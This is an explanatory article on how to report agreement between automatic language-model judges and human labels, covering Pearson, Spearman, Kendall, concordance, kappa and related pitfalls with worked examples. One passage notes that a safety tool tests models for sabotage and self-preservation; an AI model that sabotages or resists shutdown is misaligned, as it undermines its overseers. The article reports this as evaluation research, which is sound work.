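# Reporting How Well Automatic Judges Agree with Human Labels: Correlation, Significance and Repeated Runs

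## What is compared when an automatic judge is checked against people

An automatic judge is a program that scores or labels the outputs of AI systems in place of a person. Most judges today are language models. They receive a summary, a reply or a whole conversation, along with written instructions describing what counts as good or bad, and return a number or a verdict. Developers use judges because people are slow and expensive. *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organisation RAND, estimated that its best judge required less than a thousandth of both the money and the time that non-expert human graders did.

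Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Agreement Metrics for LLM-as-Judge Evaluation*, hold that an automatic judge deserves trust only after someone has validated it against human labels. According to *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025), researchers commonly treat people's ratings as the gold standard, then count the judge's exact matches if the labels are categories or compute a correlation if they are numbers.

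The result is usually reported in one line, such as this invented example, "r = 0.55, p < 0.001, averaged over three runs". Here r is a correlation, which measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together, and p is the probability of getting a correlation at least this strong if the two sets were unrelated. A reader can't tell from this line whose labels the researchers used, how many items there were, or whether many of the items came from the same source. It is also unclear whether the researchers averaged the scores from the three runs and then computed one correlation, or computed three correlations and averaged those. A judge could also score every item a full point too high and still have the same r.

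To check a judge, researchers draw a sample of items, each of which is one output to be evaluated, such as a summary. They ask several people, called the panel, to label each item, then run the judge on the same items and compare its scores with the panel's labels. A run is one complete pass of the judge over the items with a fixed prompt and fixed settings. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a second run can give different scores. For this reason, Haldar and Hockenmaier ran each of their judges three times.

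*Chain of Risk* (2026), a study of safety failures in models that write out their reasoning before answering, is a typical recent example. Three annotators and several language-model judges scored 80 samples for severity from 1 to 5. The average correlation between a judge and an annotator was 0.80 on the reasoning and 0.82 on the final answers, compared with 0.74 and 0.78 between two annotators.

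### One row for each item

All the data from such a check fits into a table with one row per item. In the invented example below, three summarisation systems, A, B and C, each summarised two news articles. Three people and three runs of one judge then scored the six summaries from 1 to 5.

| Item | Source | System | Dataset | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
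| 1 | Article 1 | A | News | 4 | 5 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | Article 1 | B | News | 4 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 3 | Article 1 | C | News | 3 | 4 | 2 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 4 | Article 2 | A | News | 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 5 | Article 2 | B | News | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 6 | Article 2 | C | News | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 2 |

The columns for source, system and dataset contain no scores, but without them an analyst cannot tell which rows belong together. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, has proposed a statistical framework that depends on such information. It models each score as a function of whether a person or a judge gave it and of properties of the item, such as its length or the system that wrote it. The judge's biases then appear as explicit quantities in the model.

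Comparing the columns requires two ideas, variance and correlation. Variance measures how spread out a set of scores is. It is the average squared distance of the scores from their mean, so it is zero when every item gets the same score. Correlation measures how closely two sets of scores vary together. If each item is plotted as a point using its two scores, the correlation is 1 when all the points lie on a rising straight line, 0 when there is no straight-line relation, and −1 when they lie on a falling line. Adding 1 to all the judge's scores does not change the correlation.

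The invented table has six columns of scores, but a correlation is calculated between two. The analyst therefore has to choose which scores to average first, and the correlation depends heavily on that choice.

| What the analyst averages before comparing | Pairs compared | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing: person 2 against run 2 | 6 | 0.44 |
| The three people; then one correlation per run, and the mean of the three | 6 per run | 0.75 |
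| The three people, and the three runs | 6 | 0.79 |
| The three people, the three runs, and each system's two items | 3 | −1.00 |

All of these figures are calculated correctly, including the last, which looks like a mistake. Averaged over people and articles, system A scores 3, B 2.5 and C 2. Averaged over runs and articles, the judge gives A 3, B 3.5 and C 4, which is the reverse order. The correlation over the six items is still 0.79 because both the people and the judge gave lower scores to the summaries of article 2. Within each article, the correlation between the averaged scores is −0.5.

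Nearly every decision in validating a judge is a choice of rows and columns. Averaging across the people's columns produces a consensus label and hides their disagreement. Averaging across runs reduces the effect of the judge's randomness. Averaging down the rows of each system compares systems instead of items, with far fewer points. Researchers also choose what counts as a row. *Chain of Risk* scored each sample against several safety principles, then pooled examples and principles into one list before computing correlations. Rao and Callison-Burch audited 24 papers and found that choices such as how to handle ties and abstentions were rarely stated. They regard a single agreement figure as ambiguous unless the level of aggregation is reported with it.

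### Order, values and the ranking of systems

Readers tend to take one number as the answer to three separate questions. The first is whether the judge puts items in the same order as people do. In the invented table it mostly does, at least over all six items, and a correlation is a reasonable way to measure that. Statisticians call this association, meaning that two sets of scores rise and fall together, whatever their levels. A developer who wants to sort ten thousand replies and read only the worst few hundred needs little more than association.

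Absolute agreement measures whether the judge gives the same values as people. In the table, the averaged scores match on two items out of six, and the judge scores a full point too high on average. That would make it unsuitable for any use that depends on a cut-off, such as "count every reply with a score of 4 or more as unsafe". *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of judges for medical text, makes the same distinction and advises reading the two kinds of figure separately. The correlations it collects from 13 studies range from 0.40 to 0.94, with a median of 0.69, but those correlations alone don't show which judges were too lenient.

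The ranking of systems can also be compared, and producing that ranking is often the reason for building a judge. A judge may order items well and still rank systems badly if its errors favour particular systems. The invented judge matches the people on system A but gives B one point too many and C two. If equally large errors had been scattered evenly over the systems, they would have tended to cancel in the averages. A judge that is noisy on single items can also rank systems correctly, because averaging a hundred items per system removes most of the noise.

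### Null hypothesis, p-value and confidence interval

A correlation would differ somewhat from one sample to another, and the remaining parts of the specimen line are meant to account for this. The null hypothesis is the assumption being tested. For a correlation, it is nearly always that the true correlation is zero, meaning that the judge's scores have no straight-line relation to the people's. The p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the null hypothesis were true.

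With only six items, the p-value can be calculated by counting. If the judge's scores were unrelated to the people's, every assignment of its six averaged scores to the six items would be equally likely. Of the 720 possible assignments, 80 give a correlation of at least 0.79 or at most −0.79, so the p-value is 80/720, or about 0.11. This is above the usual threshold of 0.05, so the correlation of 0.79 is not statistically significant here.

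In a large sample, even a weak correlation can be statistically significant, because the p-value depends on both the strength of the association and the amount of data. With 1,600 independent items, a correlation of about 0.08 is enough for a p-value below 0.001, but a judge that weakly related to human opinion would be useless for most purposes. People also often misread the p-value as the probability that the null hypothesis is true.

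A confidence interval is more informative because it gives a range of plausible values for the quantity itself. The 95% in a 95% interval describes the method, whose intervals would contain the true value 95% of the time over many repeated samples. To get their intervals, Dev and colleagues drew 1,000 new samples from their own items, each as large as the original and with repeats allowed, and recomputed the judge's average error each time. For one judge on a safety benchmark, the error was 0.098 on a normalised scale, with an interval from 0.081 to 0.115.

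### SummEval, a dataset with two panels

Real data with the layout of the invented table exist, and much work on judges relies on one set in particular. Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues (2020), in *SummEval*, picked 100 articles at random from a standard collection of CNN and Daily Mail news stories and gathered human ratings of the summaries that 16 systems had written for each. That makes 1,600 summaries. Three experts, all of whom had written about automatic summarisation in conference papers or a thesis, rated every summary, and so did five crowdworkers hired through Amazon Mechanical Turk. Each rater gave four scores from 1 to 5:

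- Coherence: whether the sentences build into a well-organised whole.
- Consistency: whether the source article supports every statement in the summary.
- Fluency: whether the individual sentences are grammatical and cleanly written.
- Relevance: whether the summary keeps the important content and leaves out the rest.

The same summary can score very differently on the four. One summary, of a story about a Buckingham Palace guard who slipped on a manhole cover, contained the word "camera" three times in a row. The experts gave it an average of 5.0 for consistency and 1.7 for fluency.

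The experts worked in two rounds. In the second, they could see each other's scores and reviewed any of their own that differed from a colleague's by more than two points. The crowdworkers had one round and saw nobody else's scores. A judge's measured agreement with people can depend heavily on which panel a researcher picks. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) reports that the same judge correlates 0.55 with the experts and 0.04 with the crowdworkers on the same summaries.

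Variance also differs between the dimensions. The systems' average expert scores for coherence range from 2.28 to 4.18. For consistency, all but three systems average between 4.65 and 4.99, so most of the ranking depends on differences of a few hundredths of a point.

Narayanan also gives practical reasons to check the identifying columns in the SummEval files. Each identifier refers to an article and repeats across all 16 systems, so a program that uses it as the only key reduces 1,600 rows to 100 without warning. One public release contains only a single averaged score per system and article, so it cannot be used to analyze individual raters. Another includes a seventeenth system and therefore has 1,700 rows, which is probably why Haldar and Hockenmaier count 1,700 examples where most work counts 1,600.

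### Two checks from AI safety evaluation

Safety researchers use judges to look for behaviour that is rare or hard to define, and they tend to validate those judges on small sets of examples. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool from the AI company Anthropic that invents scenarios to test for a chosen behaviour, such as sabotage or self-preservation, and runs them on the model under test. A judge then scores each transcript from 1 to 10 for how strongly the behaviour appears. To check the judge, the team labelled 40 transcripts by hand and scored them with 11 judge models. They measured agreement with Spearman correlation, which compares the ranks of the scores rather than the scores themselves. Claude Opus 4.1 came closest to the human labels, with a correlation of 0.86, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 with 0.75.

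That is good evidence about order, but weaker evidence about any particular behaviour, because the 40 transcripts cover 12 behaviours, with only three or four for each. Gupta and colleagues add that they had refined the judge's prompts by studying the failures of these two models, which probably helped the models rank highest.

Their main measure, however, is the share of transcripts that score 7 or more, which depends on the scores' actual values. They therefore sorted the scores into low (1 to 3), medium (4 to 6) and high (7 to 10), and found that Opus 4.1 and the human labels agreed most consistently in the low and high groups. Their evidence on ranking systems covers one behaviour, a model's tendency to favour itself when making decisions, for which the tool put four Claude models in the same order as an earlier Anthropic evaluation had. This is reassuring, but it compares the tool with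 another evaluation, not with a human ranking of the four models.

Dev and colleagues compared the judges' scores directly with human scores. One of their tests used HarmBench, a public benchmark of requests for harmful content, with 596 responses from 24 language models. Three people had marked each response 0 or 1 for whether the model complied with the request, and the sum of the three marks was the human score, from 0 to 3. The researchers measured the average distance between the judge's score and the human one, normalised so that they could compare benchmarks with different scales. They did not report a correlation for their judges. GPT-4.1 with a plain rubric had an error of 0.098, compared with 0.346 for Prometheus, an older open model trained specifically for judging.

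With an error that small, GPT-4.1 seems usable for counting harmful responses, but the error does not by itself show that the judge can tell a worse response from a better one. If nearly every response in a set were a refusal, a judge that always returned 0 would also have a small error. The gap between the two judges on the same items is more informative. The interval of 0.081 to 0.115 around GPT-4.1's figure reflects only the choice of items, because Dev and colleagues ran each judge once. They set its randomness to the minimum and expected further runs to vary little.

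## Pearson correlation and its alternatives for numeric scores

When the panel and the judge both give numeric scores, the r in a validation report is usually Pearson's correlation coefficient. Write x for the panel's score on an item, y for the judge's score on the same item, and x̄ and ȳ for the two averages over all items. Then

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) ÷ √[ Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)² ]

where Σ means "add up over all the items". The top half is large and positive when the items that people score above their own average are also the ones that the judge scores above its own average. The bottom half adjusts for how spread out the two sets of scores are, which keeps r between −1 and 1.

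Suppose people score five items 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and the judge scores the same items 3, 3, 4, 4 and 5. The human average is 3 and the judge's is 3.8.

| Item | Human score x | Judge score y | x − 3 | y − 3.8 | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 | −2 | −0.8 | 1.6 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | −1 | −0.8 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 2 | 1.2 | 2.4 |

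The products add up to 5. The squared differences add up to 10 for the people and 2.8 for the judge, so r = 5 ÷ √(10 × 2.8) = 0.945. That is slightly higher than 0.938, the best of the 13 medical correlations collected in *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare*. Yet the judge gave a middling 3 to the item that people gave the lowest possible score, and its scores were on average 0.8 points higher than people's.

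### Offset and stretch

Pearson's r does not reflect this generosity, because the formula subtracts the average from each set of scores and divides by that set's spread. Adding a constant to every judge score (an offset) or halving or doubling every score (a stretch) therefore leaves r unchanged. The judge in the example has an offset of 0.8 and also uses only three scores for five levels of quality.

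Neither fault matters for sorting items, but an offset that differs between systems distorts comparisons between them. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026), a study of how people's expectations affect their ratings of language models, compared a judge with three human raters on work that participants had produced with GPT or Claude models. The judge averaged 3.85 on the GPT work and 3.56 on the Claude work, while the human raters averaged 3.52 and 3.40. The judge's average was therefore 0.33 points above the human average for GPT but only 0.16 above it for Claude, which widened GPT's lead from 0.12 points to 0.29.

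With a cut-off, even a uniform offset can make the judge and people disagree about which items pass. If a score of 4 counts as a pass, people pass two of the five items above and the judge passes three. If 3 is enough, people pass three and the judge passes all five.

Two simple averages measure the error. The mean signed difference is the average of y − x, and it shows whether the judge scores too high or too low overall. The mean absolute error is the average size of the difference, ignoring its direction. In the example the differences are 2, 1, 1, 0 and 0, so both averages are 0.8. They differ when a judge scores some items too high and others too low, because those errors cancel in the signed average but not in the absolute one.

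Both averages require the two sets of scores to be on the same scale. *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* (2026), a study of judges for qualitative research, rescaled the automatic scores to the human range of 1 to 5 before computing the absolute error. A score s between 0 and 1, for instance, becomes 1 + 4s. An analyst should base the conversion on the end points of the two scales, because choosing the conversion that best fits the human labels would remove part of the error the analyst is trying to measure.

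The concordance correlation coefficient, which the statistician Lawrence Lin introduced in 1989, combines association and level in one number:

concordance = 2 × covariance ÷ [ variance of x + variance of y + (x̄ − ȳ)² ]

The covariance is the sum of the products divided by the number of items, 5 ÷ 5 = 1. The variances are 2 and 0.56, and the squared difference between the averages is 0.64. The concordance is therefore (2 × 1) ÷ (2 + 0.56 + 0.64) = 0.625, far below the r of 0.945. (Software that divides by one less than the number of items gives 0.651.) Subtracting 0.8 from every judge score raises the concordance to 0.781. Also stretching the scores until they are as spread out as the human ones raises it to 0.945, the same as r. So r is the concordance the judge would have if its average and spread matched those of the human scores. A large gap between r and the concordance is fairly good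 news for a developer, because offset and stretch are much easier to correct than a wrong order.

Many researchers report an intraclass correlation instead. Its absolute-agreement form, ICC(A,1), estimates the share of the variance in all the scores that comes from differences between the items, and counts a difference in level between the raters as error. For the five items it is 0.68. The consistency form ignores the difference in level and gives 0.78, so readers can't interpret a value reported only as "the ICC" without knowing which form was used.

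Sometimes the correction would change almost nothing. *Scalable AI-based clinical communication training and automated assessment* (2026) compares a judge of doctors' communication skills with the average of several human ratings. It reports an r of 0.759 and an absolute-agreement intraclass correlation of 0.746 (95% interval 0.640 to 0.830). These two values are close, so there can be little offset or stretch in the judge's scores.

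### Ranks, pairs and ties

Spearman's rho is Pearson's r computed on ranks. The lowest score becomes 1, the next becomes 2 and so on, and tied scores each get the average of the ranks they would have filled. The five judge scores become 1.5, 1.5, 3.5, 3.5 and 5, and rho is 0.949. A common shortcut is 1 − 6Σd² ÷ [n(n² − 1)], where d is the difference between an item's two ranks and n is the number of items. It is exact only when there are no ties, and here it gives 0.950.

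Kendall's tau-b works on pairs of items. A pair is concordant if the people and the judge put the same item higher, and discordant if they disagree. With C concordant and D discordant pairs,

tau-b = (C − D) ÷ √[ (C + D + Tx)(C + D + Ty) ]

where Tx counts the pairs tied only in the human scores and Ty those tied only in the judge's. Five items make ten pairs. The judge ties two of them and orders the other eight correctly, so tau-b is 8 ÷ √(8 × 10) = 0.894.

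Pearson's r uses the distances between scores, Spearman's rho uses only their ranks, and Kendall's tau-b uses only which item in each pair scores higher. The table adds three more invented judges, all scoring the same five items.

| Judge's scores for items that people score 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | r | rho | tau-b | Mean signed difference | Mean absolute error | Concordance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
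| 3, 3, 4, 4, 5 | 0.945 | 0.949 | 0.894 | +0.8 | 0.8 | 0.625 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3, 5 | 0.800 | 0.800 | 0.600 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.800 |
| 5, 1, 2, 3, 4 | 0 | 0 | 0.200 | 0 | 1.6 | 0 |
| 4, 4, 4, 4, 5 | 0.707 | 0.707 | 0.632 | +1.2 | 1.2 | 0.222 |

The judges in the first two rows have the same absolute error for different reasons. One scores items too high, while the other has the right average but swaps neighbouring items. Tau-b tends to be smaller than rho on the same data, so a tau-b of 0.6 usually indicates stronger agreement than a rho of 0.6. The third judge, which puts the worst item at the top and everything else in order, is the exception. Its tau-b is higher than its rho because rho squares the four-place error, whereas tau-b counts four wrong pairs against six right ones.

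Pearson and Spearman correlations diverge when the judge's scores rise in very uneven steps. If a judge with a 100-point scale gave the five items 1, 2, 3, 4 and 100, rho and tau-b would both be 1, but r would be 0.725. Steps on a scale from 1 to 5 can't be nearly as uneven. Rao and Callison-Burch show that the three coefficients are always equal on yes-or-no labels. They consider all three informative only on continuous scores, and for ratings from 1 to 5 they prefer a measure designed for ordered categories, such as weighted kappa.

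Coarse scales also produce many ties. Gao, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing and Evaluating Correlation Measures in NLG Meta-Evaluation*, tested 32 automatic metrics, 18 of them prompted language models, on 30 sets of human ratings. When GPT-4 Turbo scored each output once from 1 to 5, 45% of pairs were tied. Averaging ten scores per output reduced this to 18%. Human scores have ties too. In the summarisation dataset SummEval, the experts' averaged scores are tied for 10% of pairs on coherence and 67% on consistency.

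A judge can get a surprisingly high tau-b while leaving many pairs tied. The judge in the last row of the table picks out the best item and leaves six of the ten pairs tied, yet its tau-b is 0.632, because ties drop out of the numerator and also shrink the denominator. The share of pairs that the judge leaves tied is therefore worth reporting. The number of possible scores also affects the coefficients. Gao and colleagues found that averaging more samples, which gives finer scores, generally raised r and rho but hardly changed tau-b.

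They also tested how steady each coefficient is. They randomly split the inputs of each dataset into halves, ranked the 32 metrics on each half and measured how well the two rankings matched, with 1 being a perfect match. With all outputs pooled, the coefficients were about equally steady, at 0.774 for Pearson, 0.770 for Spearman and 0.753 for Kendall. When they compared only the average scores of systems, Pearson reached 0.698 and the other two about 0.485. This gap is weak evidence for preferring r when there are few points, because the same systems appear in both halves. If one system is unusual enough to dominate r, it will do so in both halves, and the metric rankings will be consistent but misleading.

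### One bad system can create a correlation

If four systems have average human scores of 3, 3, 4 and 4, and a judge gives them 3, 4, 3 and 4, the correlation is zero. Adding a fifth system that produces gibberish and gets 1 from both raises Pearson's r to 0.83, although the judge is no better at telling the first four apart. Rank correlations rise less, with Spearman's rho at 0.56 and Kendall's tau-b at 0.50.

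Machine translation researchers faced this problem before language models became judges. The Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) holds an annual competition for automatic metrics, which it long ranked by their correlation with human scores of the competing translation systems. WMT first used Spearman's rho as its official measure, but many systems were nearly equal in quality, and a metric's rho fell sharply if it put them in a slightly different order. WMT therefore changed to Pearson's r in 2014. Wei (2019), in *On conducting better validation studies of automatic metrics in natural language generation*, gave three reasons for preferring r: it is more sensitive than a rank correlation, its values can be compared across settings, and there are tests for the difference between two r values.

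The second reason looks weak in light of *Tangled up in BLEU* (Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn, 2020), which reanalysed the 2019 competition. Two of the 22 English-to-German systems were far worse than the rest. BLEU, a metric that counts word sequences shared with a human translation, had a correlation of 0.97 with the human scores across all 22 systems, but 0.81 without those two. The correlation for YiSi-2, which compares a translation directly with the source text, fell from 0.92 to −0.01, so nearly all the evidence in its favour had come from two obviously bad systems.

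An outlier can also hide a relation. In translation from Gujarati to English, YiSi-2 had a correlation of −0.57 with one outlying system included and 0.82 without it. The metric had made a serious error on that system, and removing the system would hide the error. Mathur and colleagues therefore advise against reporting only the correlation without outliers. They also identify outliers from the human scores alone, because looking for unusual combinations of human and metric scores would discard some of the metric's worst errors. They measure how far each system's human score lies from the median, divide that distance by 1.483 times the median of all such distances, and remove any system whose result exceeds 2.5.

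Correlations over a small number of systems can be unstable even without an outlier. For German-to-English translation, BLEU correlated perfectly with human scores on the systems ranked second to fifth, but the correlation was −1 on the top four, even though the two groups share three systems. Any single point has much less effect in a validation set of several hundred items, but comparisons of systems often include only ten or fifteen.

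### A narrow range of quality lowers it

The opposite distortion appears when all the items are about equally good. Suppose a judge on a 10-point scale is always off by exactly one point, scoring one item too high and one too low at each level of quality. Over 14 items, two at each human score from 2 to 8, its r is 0.89. Over four items with human scores of 7, 7, 8 and 8, the judge gives 6, 8, 7 and 9, and r is only 0.45, even though its mean absolute error is 1 in both cases.

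Statisticians call this range restriction. If the judge's errors are unrelated to quality and the judge has no stretch, then r = √[ V ÷ (V + E) ], where V is the variance of the human scores and E is the variance of the errors. So r falls when V shrinks, even if E stays the same. The concordance coefficient also falls, from 0.89 to 0.33 in the same example. The absolute error doesn't change when only V shrinks, which is a good reason to report it beside r, along with the standard deviation of the human scores (√V).

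Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, found the same mechanism in a related statistic, a reliability coefficient for checklists of yes-or-no criteria. In simulations with the judge's error rate fixed at 4.72%, the coefficient ranged from 0.01 to 0.68 depending only on how much the answers differed in quality.

Researchers can also widen the range of scores, deliberately or not. For *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), the researchers drew 300 responses from the low, middle and high thirds of the judges' scores and had people rate them. This is a sensible use of a limited labelling budget because it ensures that people see some extreme cases, but it also tends to raise the correlation. The researchers warn that their correlations, which run from 0.14 to 0.60 over five traits, apply only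 to that subset. A developer who validates a judge on hand-picked good and terrible replies, then uses it to compare two strong models, should expect a lower correlation in that comparison.

A scatter plot quickly reveals most of these problems. The human score goes on the horizontal axis and the judge's on the vertical, with a diagonal line marking where they are equal. An offset moves the points above or below the diagonal, and a squeezed scale makes their pattern flatter. A correlation that depends on one system appears as a shapeless clump with a single point far away. On a 1-to-5 scale many points coincide, so they need to be shifted slightly at random or drawn as dots whose size reflects the number of items.

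### When order and level come apart in practice

*When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026) reports most of these figures side by side. Nine people and two small open models, LLaMA-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, scored 300 responses from 0 to 100. Both models are far weaker than current leading models, and an instruction-tuned GPT-2 wrote the responses, so the results don't show how well a good judge can do today.

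| Judge | r | rho | Mean signed difference | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3-8B | 0.275 | 0.258 | +23.04 | 27.71 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.340 | 0.303 | +9.54 | 18.64 |

The two judges have similarly poor r values, with widely overlapping 95% intervals. The signed difference distinguishes them much more clearly. The last two columns imply that scores above the human average account for about 92% of LLaMA's total absolute error and 76% of Qwen's. Subtracting 23 points from every LLaMA score would bring its average in line with the human average but leave the order of its scores as unreliable as before.

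In Tiwari's results by question type, a higher correlation did not always come with a lower error. Qwen had its highest correlation, 0.678, on factual questions, where its absolute error was 19.46. On instruction following, its correlation was only 0.154, but its error of 16.39 was the lowest of the five categories. Range restriction could explain this if the 60 instruction-following responses were more alike in quality than those in other categories, but confirming it would require the spread of human scores in each category.

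*Right Order, Wrong Scale* (Lyu and Thompson, 2026) is a much larger audit. It uses an existing survey in which American workers rated AI responses to tasks from their own occupations on a nine-point scale, where 7 or more meant usable without edits. It compares 4,501 of those ratings with the scores of 33 judge configurations, each a combination of a model, a prompt and settings. In the paper's example, a worker rates five case summaries 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9, and a judge rates them 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. All three correlations are 1, but the worker finds three summaries usable and the judge finds none. The concordance coefficient would be 0.2.

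The real judges varied almost as much. Workers found 61.1% of the responses acceptable, while the judges accepted between 3.0% and 97.9%. To measure how well each judge ranked responses, Lyu and Thompson took pairs of responses to the same task with different worker scores, and gave the judge one point for the right order and half a point for a tie. Guessing would average 0.5, and 25 of the 33 configurations scored at least 0.60. Claude Opus 4.7 and a fine-tuned judge scored 0.595 and 0.596 on this measure, but the average scores they gave were 4.4 points apart on the nine-point scale.

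A judge's average score can be close to the workers' average even when the judge accepts the wrong share of responses. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, had the smallest mean signed difference among the judges, +0.12, and still accepted 78.4% of responses. Its scores were bunched near the cut-off, so a small difference in placement moved many of them across it. Lyu and Thompson also used labelled data to adjust each judge's scores to match the average worker rating. This nearly eliminated the average error, but applying the cut-off of 7 to the adjusted scores still gave an acceptance share that was typically wrong by 10.7 percentage points. Adjusting directly for the probability of acceptance worked far better, though a constant fitted to the labels did about as well without any judge. Each response had only one worker's rating, which makes the measures of order noisier, but random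 noise in the ratings should not produce a steady gap between the averages.

The validation report for *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark for legal reasoning in German, gives Pearson and Spearman correlations because the benchmark is meant to rank systems. It also gives the absolute error, because a uniformly strict judge can have a high r, and a separate measure for the pass mark in German legal grading.

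### Whether "strong" has a meaning

Authors often attach adjectives to correlations, such as "strong" for anything above 0.6, but these bands are conventions that people apply loosely. *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026) describes an overall r of 0.729 between a judge and 16 experts as part of a "moderate-to-strong" agreement. On one dimension, where the paper calls a rho of 0.700 moderate, the judge's average was 3.50 and the experts' was 4.59, a gap of more than a point that no adjective for the correlation would reveal.

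The examples above show that r depends on the items as well as the judge, so a fixed band for r can't rate the judge alone. The judge that was always wrong by one point would be "strong" on one set of items and fail on another. Zhu makes this objection to a published rule that treats a reliability below 0.7 as a sign that a model is incapable of judging. The bands also ignore which coefficient is used, even though tau-b tends to be lower than the others. The median of 0.69 in the healthcare review is taken over ten Pearson correlations and three Spearman ones.

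It is more useful to convert r into the share of pairs the judge puts in the wrong order. If the two sets of scores follow a bivariate normal distribution, the chance that the judge orders a random pair of items the same way people do is ½ + arcsin(r) ÷ π, with the angle in radians. For r = 0.6 this is about 0.70, so a "strong" judge gets roughly three pairs in ten wrong. That may be good enough for deciding which replies a person should read first, but it would be a poor basis for telling a user which of two answers is better.

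A minimum correlation can still serve as a first filter. *Judge's Verdict* (2025), a comparison of language models as judges, required one before testing how closely the judges matched people's actual labels, and based its thresholds partly on "statistical conventions". The second test matters more if the labels will be used for counting. Lyu and Thompson repeatedly chose a judge on half of their tasks and checked it on the other half. When they chose the judge with the best ordering, its estimate of the share of acceptable responses was off by 10.5 percentage points on average. When they chose the judge with the smallest error in that share, the average error was 5.8 points, and ordering accuracy was only 0.018 lower.

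## Agreement statistics for verdicts, categories and preferences

Many judges return a verdict, such as whether a reply is harmful or a summary is faithful to its article, instead of a score. Four counts describe how the judge's verdicts compare with the human ones. The counts below come from an example by Rao and Callison-Burch, with the labels changed to "harmful" and "harmless".

| | Judge: harmful | Judge: harmless | Total |
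|---|---|---|---|
| People: harmful | 5 true positives (TP) | 5 misses (FN) | 10 |
| People: harmless | 0 false alarms (FP) | 90 true negatives (TN) | 90 |
| Total | 5 | 95 | 100 |

Accuracy is the share of replies on which the judge and the people give the same verdict, here 95 ÷ 100 = 0.95. Precision is the share of the judge's "harmful" verdicts that people confirm, 5 ÷ 5 = 1. Recall is the share of the harmful replies that the judge finds, 5 ÷ 10 = 0.5.

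The accuracy looks excellent for a judge that misses half of the harmful replies. Harmful replies are rare in this set, so even a judge that always answers "harmless" has an accuracy of 0.90. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement expected by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

People call 10% of the replies harmful and the judge calls 5% harmful. If their verdicts were independent, both would choose "harmful" on 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.005 of the replies and "harmless" on 0.90 × 0.95 = 0.855. The expected agreement is therefore 0.86, and kappa is (0.95 − 0.86) ÷ 0.14 = 0.643. For the judge that always answers "harmless", the expected and observed agreement are both 0.90, so its kappa is 0. Haldar and Hockenmaier give an example in which an observed agreement of 90% is slightly worse than chance. Two raters who each use the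 same label 95% of the time would agree on 90.5% of items by chance.

The phi coefficient measures association between two yes-or-no labels:

phi = (TP × TN − FP × FN) ÷ √[ (TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN) ]

In the example, phi is 450 ÷ √(5 × 10 × 90 × 95) = 0.688. Phi is undefined for the judge that always answers "harmless", because the formula divides by zero.

### One number under five names

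If "harmful" is coded as 1 and "harmless" as 0, Pearson's r, Spearman's rho and Kendall's tau-b all equal phi. Putting zeros and ones into the formula for Pearson's r gives phi directly. Spearman's rho is r computed on ranks. With only two labels, all the zeros share one average rank and all the ones share another, so ranking only shifts and stretches the labels, which leaves r unchanged.

For Kendall's tau-b, a concordant pair consists of one true positive and one true negative, so there are 5 × 90 = 450 concordant pairs. A discordant pair consists of one miss and one false alarm, so there are 5 × 0 = 0 discordant pairs. The human labels differ on 10 × 90 = 900 pairs and the judge's labels differ on 5 × 95 = 475, so tau-b is 450 ÷ √(900 × 475), again 0.688. The Matthews correlation coefficient, which is common in machine learning, has the same formula as phi.

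A table listing all five at 0.69 therefore contains only one piece of evidence. Rao and Callison-Burch recommend reporting just one of them, along with kappa. Their audit doesn't show that the mistake is widespread, since it identifies no paper that lists the redundant coefficients for raw yes-or-no labels. Of the 24 papers, 11 mainly concerned graded scores, 7 pairwise preferences, 3 yes-or-no verdicts, 2 panels of judges and 1 labels with several categories. Readers could easily misapply the rule to one paper, on a method called CheckEval. Its judge answers yes-or-no questions, but the correlations are computed on ratings that combine the answers, so the coefficients need not be equal.

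### The gap between kappa and phi

Kappa is never further from zero than phi, and the two are equal only if the judge and the people use "harmful" equally often or both coefficients are zero. Suppose people call 50 of 100 replies harmful and the judge flags only 10, all correctly. Phi is then 0.33 and kappa is 0.20, and they differ because the people's rate is 50% and the judge's is 10%.

The gap doesn't show the direction of that difference. A judge that flags 90 replies, including all 50 harmful ones, has the same phi (0.33) and kappa (0.20). On the original 100 replies, the lenient judge in the first table misses five harmful replies and raises no false alarms, which gives a phi of 0.688 and a kappa of 0.643. A strict judge that finds all ten harmful replies but wrongly flags nine harmless ones has the same phi and kappa.

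In use, the lenient judge would let through half of the harmful replies, while the strict one would let through none but would give reviewers nine harmless replies to read. Precision and recall show this difference, at 1 and 0.5 for the lenient judge and 0.53 and 1 for the strict one. Printing the four counts is better still, because readers can compute every other statistic from them.

### When one category dominates

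Kappa also depends on how common each label is, even if the judge's behaviour stays the same. A judge that correctly labels 90% of harmful replies and 90% of harmless ones has a kappa of 0.80 if half the replies are harmful, 0.43 if 5% are, and 0.14 if 1% are. Kappas are therefore hard to compare or average across datasets or criteria with different label rates.

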